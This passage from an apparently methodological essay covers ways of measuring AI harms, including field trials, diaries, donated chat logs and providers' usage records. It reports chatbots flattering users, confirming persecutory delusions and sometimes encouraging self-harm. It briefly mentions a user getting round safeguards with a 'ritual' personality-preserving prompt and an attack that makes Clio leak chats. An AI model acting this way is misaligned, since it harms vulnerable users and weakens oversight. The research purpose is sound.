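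Several studies have come closer to measuring this harm than the Manchester trial did. Adams and his co-authors showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced supervisors without telling them which ones used AI. The supervisors could not tell them apart. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 percent. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, adds that only 20 of the 80 reports involved AI, and quotes Adams as estimating a fall from the 50th to about the 36th percentile in perceived accuracy. The lower rating is weak evidence that the AI-assisted reports contained more errors, because the result was only just significant (p = 0.038), accuracy was one of several qualities rated, and the supervisors were judging how accurate a report seemed. The equal approval rate is more worrying, because it suggests that supervisors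 would not stop a worse report.

In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) examined AI-written witness statements from victims of domestic abuse in Hertfordshire, England. They found small errors and omissions, and some invented details. Experienced officers wrote better statements than the software, but it helped people who had difficulty writing. The pilot did not assign the software at random, so it can show which errors occur but not reliably how many more there are than before.

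An error may also affect what people later remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, and tested the effect of an AI-generated report a day later. According to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in the report distorted people's memories, and safeguards such as actively reviewing it gave only partial protection. An officer who approves a wrong report might therefore misremember the incident and repeat the error in court. However, this was a laboratory study, and its participants had only read about the incident rather than attended it as an officer would have.

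To study the harm itself, researchers could run a field experiment that randomly assigns officers to write reports with or without AI. Trained readers could then compare a sample of the submitted reports with the footage and count the serious false statements that remained after review. The readers should not know which reports used AI. The researchers could then follow those cases to see what happened to the people involved.

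Detecting an increase in serious errors would require many more reports. Suppose that 2 percent of ordinary reports contain a serious false statement and that AI doubles this to 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 independent reports in each group. If errors cluster by officer as much as writing times did in Manchester, they would need roughly 2,000 in each group, more than five times as many reports as the trial had. Researchers often measure speed instead because every report takes time to write, but few contain a serious error.

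### Planning for refusals

In August 2025 METR began a second study with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning programmers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). But METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real time saving was probably larger.

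The main problem with METR's experiment was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with working without AI.

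An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose programmers withhold 40 percent of their work, measured by how long it takes without AI. AI would save 60 percent of the time on that part and 10 percent on the rest. The trial sees only the rest and reports a saving of 10 percent. The true figure is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%

If next year's AI saved 80 percent on the withheld work and still saved 10 percent on the rest, the true saving would rise to 38 percent, but the trial's estimate would stay at 10 percent. People would probably also withhold more tasks, so this kind of trial becomes less informative as the tools improve.

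Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for METR's study. The 30 to 50 percent is a share of programmers, not of work, and METR has no times for tasks that people never submitted. The blogger TFD (2026) made a rough estimate in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut time by 6 percent across all the data, and by 12 percent on tasks where the programmer had predicted a saving of at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the work was missing and that it resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of 20 percent. This is a useful illustration, but it can't correct the estimate, because the tasks people refuse to submit may be unlike any they did submit.

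It helps to ask participants to list all their work, including the tasks they won't allow the researchers to randomise. If the researchers in the invented example knew that 40 percent was missing, and assumed that AI helped at least as much there, they could put the true saving at between 10 and 46 percent. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also randomise programmers instead of tasks, so that nobody could choose which tasks were randomised, but then more people might refuse to take part.

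How refusals harm a study depends on when they happen. Adams and colleagues excluded officers who opted out before assignment, which kept the comparison fair but limited the result to willing officers. Refusals after assignment can bias the comparison. In METR's second study, one programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If others skipped only the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

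The same bias can make a tool look safer than it is in ordinary use. The employees who refuse to work without AI, and so are missing from the trial, are likely to be those who rely on it most, and they may also check it least.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

In METR's first study, programmers rarely used AI on tasks where it was not allowed. The researchers checked 54 screen recordings of these tasks and found three in which the programmer had used it. Programmers could still use search engines, so the control condition was not completely free of AI.

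When more people break the rules, the measured effect shrinks. If 80 percent of the AI group and 30 percent of the control group use the tool, usage differs by only 50 percentage points, so the difference in outcomes between the groups will be about half the effect of using the tool. Researchers can correct for this if they know both percentages, but they need logs or recordings to measure them, because employees may not admit to breaking an employer's rule.

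In many offices a ban on AI no longer works, because staff have chatbots on their phones. Researchers can instead randomise something they do control, such as training, a reminder to use the tool, or access to a better version. This answers a narrower but often more practical question. For example, an agency that can't stop its staff from using AI can still decide whether to require a second person to check the output.

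### Different effects in different schools

Two randomised trials of AI tutors, both reported in 2026, gave different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms used Google's tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The researchers gave teachers in both groups the same training, so that better teaching would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI, and an outside firm wrote the tests. Scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher in the AI classrooms, equivalent to moving a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent interval, 0.03 to 0.49, is wide for so many pupils because there were only 48 classrooms.

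*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used the Khan Academy website and its AI tutor during remedial mathematics sessions. It estimates a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as from practising on Khan Academy without AI. The pupils rarely used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for a keen pupil, but that most pupils did not use it that way.

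Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the interval for Sierra Leone includes the Tennessee result. The trials also differed in the tutor, the pupils, the teacher's role and the length of use, and two trials aren't enough to tell which of these matters. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson around the tutor and 69 percent of pupils used it for at least 12 hours, which may be why the result was better than in Tennessee. The interval around each estimate covers only chance variation within that trial, not how the effect might differ at another school. To apply a result elsewhere, an analyst needs trials of the same tool at many sites, all measuring the same outcome.

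Effects also vary within a site. In Sierra Leone the gain was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. If that trend is linear, pupils who started about 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing. Harm could be just as uneven, so trials should report results for the people most likely to be hurt, even when the average is reassuring.

When use is low, a product's effect can be reported in two ways. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy in math intervention*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a gain of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active use. A school deciding whether to buy the product should look first at the 0.06 to 0.08, since it cannot assume that its pupils will be more active. For harm, a company might prefer to cite the average effect over everyone with access, while a critic might prefer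 the effect on heavy users. A risk case needs both figures and the number of heavy users.

### When researchers cannot randomise

Natural experiments can cover changes that no researcher could impose. Suppose a software firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and a researcher compares the firm's records before and after the order. Proposed code changes per developer have doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed has not risen.

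It would be hard to tell how much of this was due to AI. The order came at the same time as the tools, and people under such an order can split one change into two. Becker and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies that counted code changes, which is why they defined the tasks before assigning them. The steady rate of reversals would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because reviewers may find fewer of the mistakes if they cannot keep up. Even if they find every mistake, doubling the number of changes at the same failure rate doubles the number of failures.

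A study of skill loss comes closer to measuring a real harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they used AI for only some examinations, and the rate in the others was 22.4 percent. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to point out growths.

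But the clinics also did far more examinations in the second period, about 1,400 compared with about 800, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for. The study also had no comparison clinics without AI during the same months, so it could not show whether detection was falling anyway. With such clinics, the researchers could have subtracted the change there from the change in the AI clinics, a method called difference-in-differences. Adams and colleagues used this method as a second check on their police trial, with a year of data and 6,084 reports, and again found no significant saving.

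Even so, a fall of six percentage points in three months is a good reason to run an experiment. A health service could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for six months and then have all of them work without it for a few weeks. Patients in the AI group would still have a doctor and an approved tool, so it should be possible to run this trial ethically.

### Consent, and experiments on offenders

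In Sierra Leone, parents and teachers gave consent, and pupils agreed to take part. The police officers in Manchester could withdraw at any time. The people they wrote about had no such choice, although a false sentence in a report would hurt them rather than the officer. Most field experiments in public services have this problem. An experiment is easier to defend when the agency would have introduced the tool anyway and the researchers add checks that would otherwise have been missing.

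For about four months, until early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They told no one on the forum. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used an AI model to guess personal details about a user, such as age and politics, from old posts. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but they did neither. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were furious, and the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

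A draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, but nobody assigned the human comments at random, so the comparison was weaker than it looked. Secrecy made the setting realistic, since people argue differently when they know they may be talking to a machine. The researchers could instead have recruited forum users who agreed in advance to receive some AI-written replies over the following months without knowing which ones. Those users would have been more suspicious than usual, which might have reduced the measured effect, but researchers should accept that loss. The secret experiment made it harder for others to get permission for better studies.

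An experiment on real offenders would be unacceptable even if they consented. To measure how much AI adds to fraud, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a group of fraudsters and count the victims. The researchers would be helping to defraud people who could not consent.

Such an experiment would also fail for practical reasons. Researchers have no list of fraudsters to sample from, and fraudsters who volunteered for a university study would be unusual. People in the control group could still use AI by downloading a model that no one can switch off. Offenders also have good reason to lie about their results.

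So researchers experiment on potential victims instead of offenders. An employer can send staff harmless fake phishing emails, some written by AI, to see who clicks. Volunteers can exchange messages with an AI for seven days while researchers measure how far they come to trust it. A bank can randomly assign different warnings to customers about to make a suspicious transfer and count how much money they lose. The researchers decide what the attack looks like in each case, so these studies don't show how many criminals would choose to use AI or what they would do with it.

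## Using diaries, repeated surveys and donated chat logs

An experiment measures outcomes that researchers chose beforehand, so it can miss the events leading up to them. Suppose an AI summary gives a caseworker the wrong date, she catches it, and from then on she keeps her own notes as well. A study that counts wrong decisions would not record any of this, and she may have forgotten the details by the time of a later survey. A diary kept that week would record that the date was wrong, that she caught it, and that she then started keeping her own notes.

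A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm. Near misses are usually more common than actual harms, and they show which checks are preventing harm.

### Designing a diary

Participants can write diary entries at fixed times, when randomly prompted, or after each event of a given kind. Random prompts, a method called experience sampling, are good for measuring moods because they reach people at ordinary moments, but they miss most rare events. Someone who chats with an AI for 20 of their 960 waking minutes each day, and gets five prompts a day for two weeks, will probably be chatting when only one or two of the 70 prompts arrive. Entries after each event should cover every chat, but people tend to skip them when busy, and they may also skip checking the AI's work at those times.

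Researchers can combine these schedules. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) tested a companion program for 14 days, with a check-in every morning, entries made in the moment and a reflection every evening. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the prompts into the chat software, which asked for a mood rating at the first login of the day and again after five and ten minutes of chatting.

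A week-long diary can capture office tasks that people repeat daily. But emotional reliance may build up over months, and few people will keep a daily diary for that long. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) instead asked people in romantic relationships with AI companions for screenshots of key moments from any point in the relationship. Screenshots preserve the exact words, but participants choose which ones to share, so uneventful weeks are probably missing.

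Paying participants keeps them in a diary study, but it can affect what they write. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* paid up to $30 depending on the number of entries, which may encourage people to find something to report. Paying by the day is safer, provided that participants earn as much for reporting that nothing happened as for reporting something dramatic.

Where possible, researchers should also collect the chat logs, because the diary shows what a person felt and did next, while the log shows what the AI wrote. *RealCompanion* (2026) draws on transcripts from ten people with AI companions. On 217 of the 430 days of use, the companion sent the first message. People would probably not mention that when answering a survey question about how often they turn to their companion.

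### A week of Copilot diaries

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, used diaries to study how staff worked with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. In late 2024 the department gave 1,000 staff a licence. About 70 percent of them had volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. In November it asked them to keep a diary for a week, even if they never used Copilot. For each task they recorded how long it took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and how they checked and changed it. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks, a response rate of 32 percent.

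Generating images with Copilot initially appeared to save an average of 1.5 hours per task. But people often discarded the image, or had made it only because they had Copilot. When the evaluators treated the time spent on these images as lost, the average became a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents still showed a saving of 1.3 hours. A survey asking only whether Copilot saves time would not have revealed this difference.

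The entries about checking matter more for a risk case. For 51 percent of the emails written with Copilot, people said they spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without it. When trust in a tool leads to a client being harmed, weaker checking is an early step. But the diaries cannot show whether these people trusted Copilot too much or its emails needed less correction.

The ministry also asked whether people had come across false information presented as fact. Twenty-two percent said yes, 43 percent said no, and most of the others were unsure or did not answer. The 22 percent is not an error rate, because people who check less notice fewer errors. The ministry asked only once, about the whole pilot. If it had asked after every task, it could have seen which kinds of work produced the errors and how people caught them.

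To test the diaries, evaluators watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. In the diaries, people had reported saving an average of 0.6 hours on data analysis. In the observed sessions, people using Copilot in Excel took 25 minutes, compared with 21 for those without it, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7. Copilot users made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but again scored far lower for accuracy. METR found a similar gap between felt and measured speed among programmers. The Copilot comparisons had at most three people on each side, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The samples are also too small to support the ministry's conclusion that bias had little effect on the time savings reported in the diaries.

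The low response rate is a bigger problem. Seventy-two percent of respondents were satisfied with Copilot, but that is about 215 people, or 23 percent of everyone the ministry asked. The evaluators compared respondents with the rest of the department on characteristics such as age and grade, found few differences, and judged the sample representative. But people who disliked Copilot may have ignored the diary for that reason, and this comparison could not detect that. Volunteers also returned 82 percent of the diaries, although they held only about 70 percent of the licences.

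The diary had no comparison group either. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed users and a comparison group. A good study would combine the two designs by having people with and without the tool keep a short diary.

### Dropout, changed behaviour and unnoticed harm

The longer a study lasts, the more people leave it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. About 700 of the 743 missing people had left the website through which the researchers recruited them, so few had actively refused. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which uses answers from the first survey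 to estimate each person's chance of returning. It cannot fully adjust for something the first survey did not measure, such as a breakdown between the two surveys.

Some studies don't report their dropouts. Deng and colleagues report 2,142 mood ratings from 102 people, exactly three a day per person for seven days. Participants usually miss some entries, so the 102 are probably only the people who finished everything, and they may be steadier than those who didn't.

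Keeping a diary can also change what people do. The share of licence holders who used Copilot was 67 percent in the main diary week and averaged 64 percent over the pilot, so the diary does not seem to have drawn in many extra users. But people who have to report whether they checked each output may start checking, which would make the tool look safer than it normally is.

People may not notice what is happening to them, and this is the most important source of error when studying severe harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm linked to chatbots, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Social isolation appears in 84 percent of the second-hand reports but only 31 percent of the users' own. Loss of insight, meaning that the person could no longer recognise that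 something was wrong, appears in 60 percent of the second-hand reports and 22 percent of the users' own. The two groups of reports mostly concern different people, and relatives may write in about worse cases. Even so, a diary study of harmful chatbot use should ask each participant to name someone close to them who will also answer questions.

Diaries suit users and victims better than offenders, who would be creating evidence against themselves if they wrote honestly. Victims' diaries can help fill a gap in the fraud example, because crime reports mostly cover people who lost money. A panel of bank customers could record every suspicious message they received for a month, whether they replied, and what made them stop. The records would give an estimate of how many attempts people receive, whether or not they involve AI, and which defences work.

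### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Repeated surveys can be part of an experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

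The clearest effect of random assignment was on time spent chatting. People assigned to text chatted for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one.

The main results on loneliness are harder to interpret. At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, and those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. But the assignment also affected daily use. If two people both chat for six minutes a day, the one with the expressive voice is a typical user and the one with text is an unusually keen one, so the groups are no longer alike. It would be better to first report the difference between the assigned groups without adjusting for daily use.

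The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores at the start. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Chatting may have made people lonelier, but a person whose relationship ended in the second week might also have become lonelier and then chatted more. Daily diary entries on mood and use could show whether the loneliness or the heavier use came first. To test whether heavy use causes these changes, researchers could ask a random half of heavy users to cut down for a month.

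The trial also cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely on average, because everyone in it used one. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the time of year could explain that. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the result may not hold for someone who talks to a companion chatbot all evening.

### Companions over two weeks and a year

Deng and colleagues followed people who already used AI companions through a week of daily chats and a week without any. Mood rose during the chats. Depression scores fell over the first week in the two groups that had started with the most distress. This drop could reflect help from the companion or the tendency of people with unusually high scores to score lower on the next test, and the study had no comparison group to separate the two.

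The paper puts more weight on the finding that one group's depression scores rose again after the chats stopped. That group had ten people, and the reported test statistic, 1.05, does not match the reported p-value of 0.040. A value of 1.05 would normally give a p-value of about 0.29. Even if the rise is real, the chats may have done delayed damage, or they may have been helping and the benefit ended with them. A regulator would draw opposite conclusions from these explanations, so the next study should let a random half of participants keep chatting through the second week.

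In two surveys a year apart, Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to keep using Character.AI, and that those using it more at the second survey had lower well-being. These people also spent less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link. The researchers interpret this as companions displacing human contact. They may well be right, but the study is weak evidence about which change came first. Current use, time with people and current well-being were all measured at the second survey, so people may have started seeing less of their friends before they used the service more. How much they used it at the first survey did not directly predict their later well-being. Two surveys a year apart cannot establish the order of events, but short monthly surveys might.

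Chat logs can show what reliance looks like. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people increasingly turning to AI companions for reassurance and help with personal problems. One participant told the companion they were sad to be venting to an AI because they felt they had no one else. The person valued the conversation but was also distressed by needing it, so the entry doesn't support a simple account of either harm or benefit.

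### How people donate their logs

Under European data-protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect conversations and paid donors $5 for them. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers built a browser tool that let Character.AI users export their chats and remove sensitive passages first.

Each step in collecting donated chat logs leaves a more selected group. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study of 2,884 regular ChatGPT users, of whom 767 finished and donated their history. The researchers later asked these donors for more data and obtained 425 usable histories. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the 237 donors tended to confide more in the chatbot, but heavy users were less likely to donate. A sample of donors may therefore underrepresent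 the people at greatest risk.

Donating also carries risks. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers kept no link between donors and their data. This protected donors' privacy, but the researchers warned them that it also meant their histories could not be deleted later. Friends and relatives whose secrets appear in the chats usually have no say in the donation.

### Logs from people who had delusions

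The most detailed evidence on severe harm comes from people who believe a chatbot damaged them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 19 such people, which contain 391,562 messages. The researchers obtained the logs either directly or through the Human Line Project, a support group. All 19 people show delusional thinking in their logs because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of it.

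The researchers defined 28 labels, such as "user expresses isolation", and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560, the model's labels matched the majority of human readers 78 percent of the time. It did worse on violent thoughts, one of the most serious labels. Two researchers read all 133 messages it had marked and confirmed only 82. Automated counts of rare events need this kind of check before anyone uses them in a risk case.

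Logs like these are useful for tracing how an episode develops. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another got a chatbot to write a ritual message meant to preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into successive new conversations. A survey would probably miss that workaround. Across the logs, when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages, and conversations went on more than twice as long after such messages.

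The logs also show that certain failures happen. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. For violent thoughts, the paper gives the rate of encouragement as a third in most places but 17 percent in one, so anyone citing it would need to check the data. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for testing chatbots on long, realistic conversations involving vulnerable people, which would show whether newer models fail in the same way.

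It is harder to say whether the chatbot caused the delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) suggests that user and chatbot may strengthen each other's false beliefs, or that the person would have got worse whatever the chatbot wrote. A log in which the chatbot agrees with a delusion fits both accounts, and contradicting a delusion often doesn't help either. Statistical models of who introduces an idea and who takes it up can narrow this down, but they cannot show what the same person would have done without a chatbot.

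Moore and colleagues found flattery or similar behaviour in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, but they had no logs from people who stayed well for comparison. If the rate is just as high in ordinary chats, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people were harmed.

None of this shows how common such episodes are. Morrin and colleagues say the same of their 185 reports, which they treat as an early signal, much as drug regulators treat reports of side effects. Those reports also came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. Many of the dated cases began in mid-2025, soon after an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, but the support group's form opened that August, and people may have reported what was recent.

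Dividing 185 by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would give a meaningless rate, because most people who are harmed will never find the form and some who fill it in would have become ill anyway. If 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that is 180,000 people among 900 million users, and many of them will have been talking to a chatbot at the time.

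Following a random sample of users would avoid this selection, but the sample would have to be very large. If chatbots cause a severe episode in one user in 10,000 each year, a panel of 10,000 users would contain about one such case a year, along with two from other causes. Only health records and chatbot providers' records cover enough people. The providers have begun to publish estimates of how many users are in distress.

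## Reading the usage records of AI providers

An AI company's records cover enough people for rare harms to appear in them, but its staff can't read millions of private conversations. The staff use language models to read and sort the conversations, and publish only totals and short summaries. A mistake at any of these stages can change the published figure.

### From conversation to published figure

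*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a language model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. The software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a final automated check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

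Clio derives its clusters from the conversations rather than from a list drawn up in advance, so it can find misuse that nobody was looking for. Anthropic used it to identify and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines and could not have been detected from any single conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. That is good evidence that Clio can sort chats by topic, but recognising a delusion or a manipulative reply is a harder judgement. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) makes the same point and asks researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

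Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. The appendix explains why the system's clusters can make harm look more common than it is. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault even in a good one. The instructions for describing clusters also encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Cluster sizes are unreliable too, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a conversation about several topics goes into only one of them. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including "nothing notable", to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to see what each category contains.

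Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before giving it to outside researchers. They removed all the answers to one question because they suspected that its wording had misled the model. But they don't compare the descriptions with the conversations, so they can miss a description that is plausible but false.

Privacy rules limit what these systems can reveal about rare harms. If the minimum cluster size were 100 accounts, 20 people using the same new method of fraud would not appear as a separate cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after an outside audit, although the auditors, from Imperial College London, tried for two weeks to identify users and failed to identify any.

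Some researchers want stronger privacy protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) cites an attack in which someone plants conversations in the data and gets Clio to leak part of another user's chat. Anthropic considers this impractical because an attacker would not know when it was sampling conversations or what it was asking about them. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. With a stricter limit, the results can reveal less about a harm that occurs in only a few conversations.

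OpenAI has a related system that uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for cases where its models behaved badly. Each judgement includes an explanation of what went wrong and quoted evidence. The quotations make the judgement easier to check for anyone with permission to read them.

### Why most flags for rare harms are wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags will be correct.

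A provider that published the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would overstate it elevenfold. If it knows both of the classifier's error rates, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful conversations caught − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But the provider has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.105% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate 44 harmful conversations instead of 100, and if it believed the rate was 0.11%, its estimate would be negative.

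Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations is safer. If they read 400 of the 1,090, they should confirm about 33 of the flags, which would put the share of correct flags at roughly 6 to 11 percent.

The harmful conversations that the classifier missed are much harder to count. There are ten among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations, so someone who read 10,000 at random would probably find none. The provider can instead read the conversations that the classifier came closest to flagging. It can also add known harmful conversations and count how many the classifier catches, though invented ones may be easier to recognise than real ones.

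False alarms matter even more when a provider counts users rather than messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and its errors are independent. Among people who send 100 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about one person in 1,000 each week.

### Conversations that may weaken judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or weaken users' control over their own lives by leaving moral judgements or personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner, to the AI. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate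 or severe.

The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140. In some, Claude told users they were right that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude more often agreed with what users already believed than made up claims of its own.

Across all three measures combined, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use the product, and it could fall just because a company attracted more of them.

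These figures describe potential harm, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent a user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that went against their own values. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others immediately regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

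Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who are harmed may never return to the chat to mention it. That is plausible, but false alarms inflate the rates. As with donated logs, it is also unclear what these users would have done without the chatbot.

More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this validation is weaker than it sounds because it counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a success. For distorting beliefs, the model rated roughly 6,000 conversations as moderate and 1,200 as severe. If it had mistaken even a tenth of the truly moderate conversations for severe ones, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

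They also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate applies Claude's rate to a service with different users and perhaps a different model, although they expect rates to vary a lot between providers. They have published their prompts so that other companies can measure their own rates, which would be a much better basis for a total.

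Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so the study looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the mix of people sending ratings may also have changed. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will send a thumbs down about broken code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

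In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were lower only when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning sign, and training models mainly to please users might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts with a preference model, which companies use to score replies during training. The preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged harmful replies by much.

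### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of distress among chatbot users. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. With 800 million weekly users, the first two figures come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

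For a long time OpenAI did not collect such figures. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

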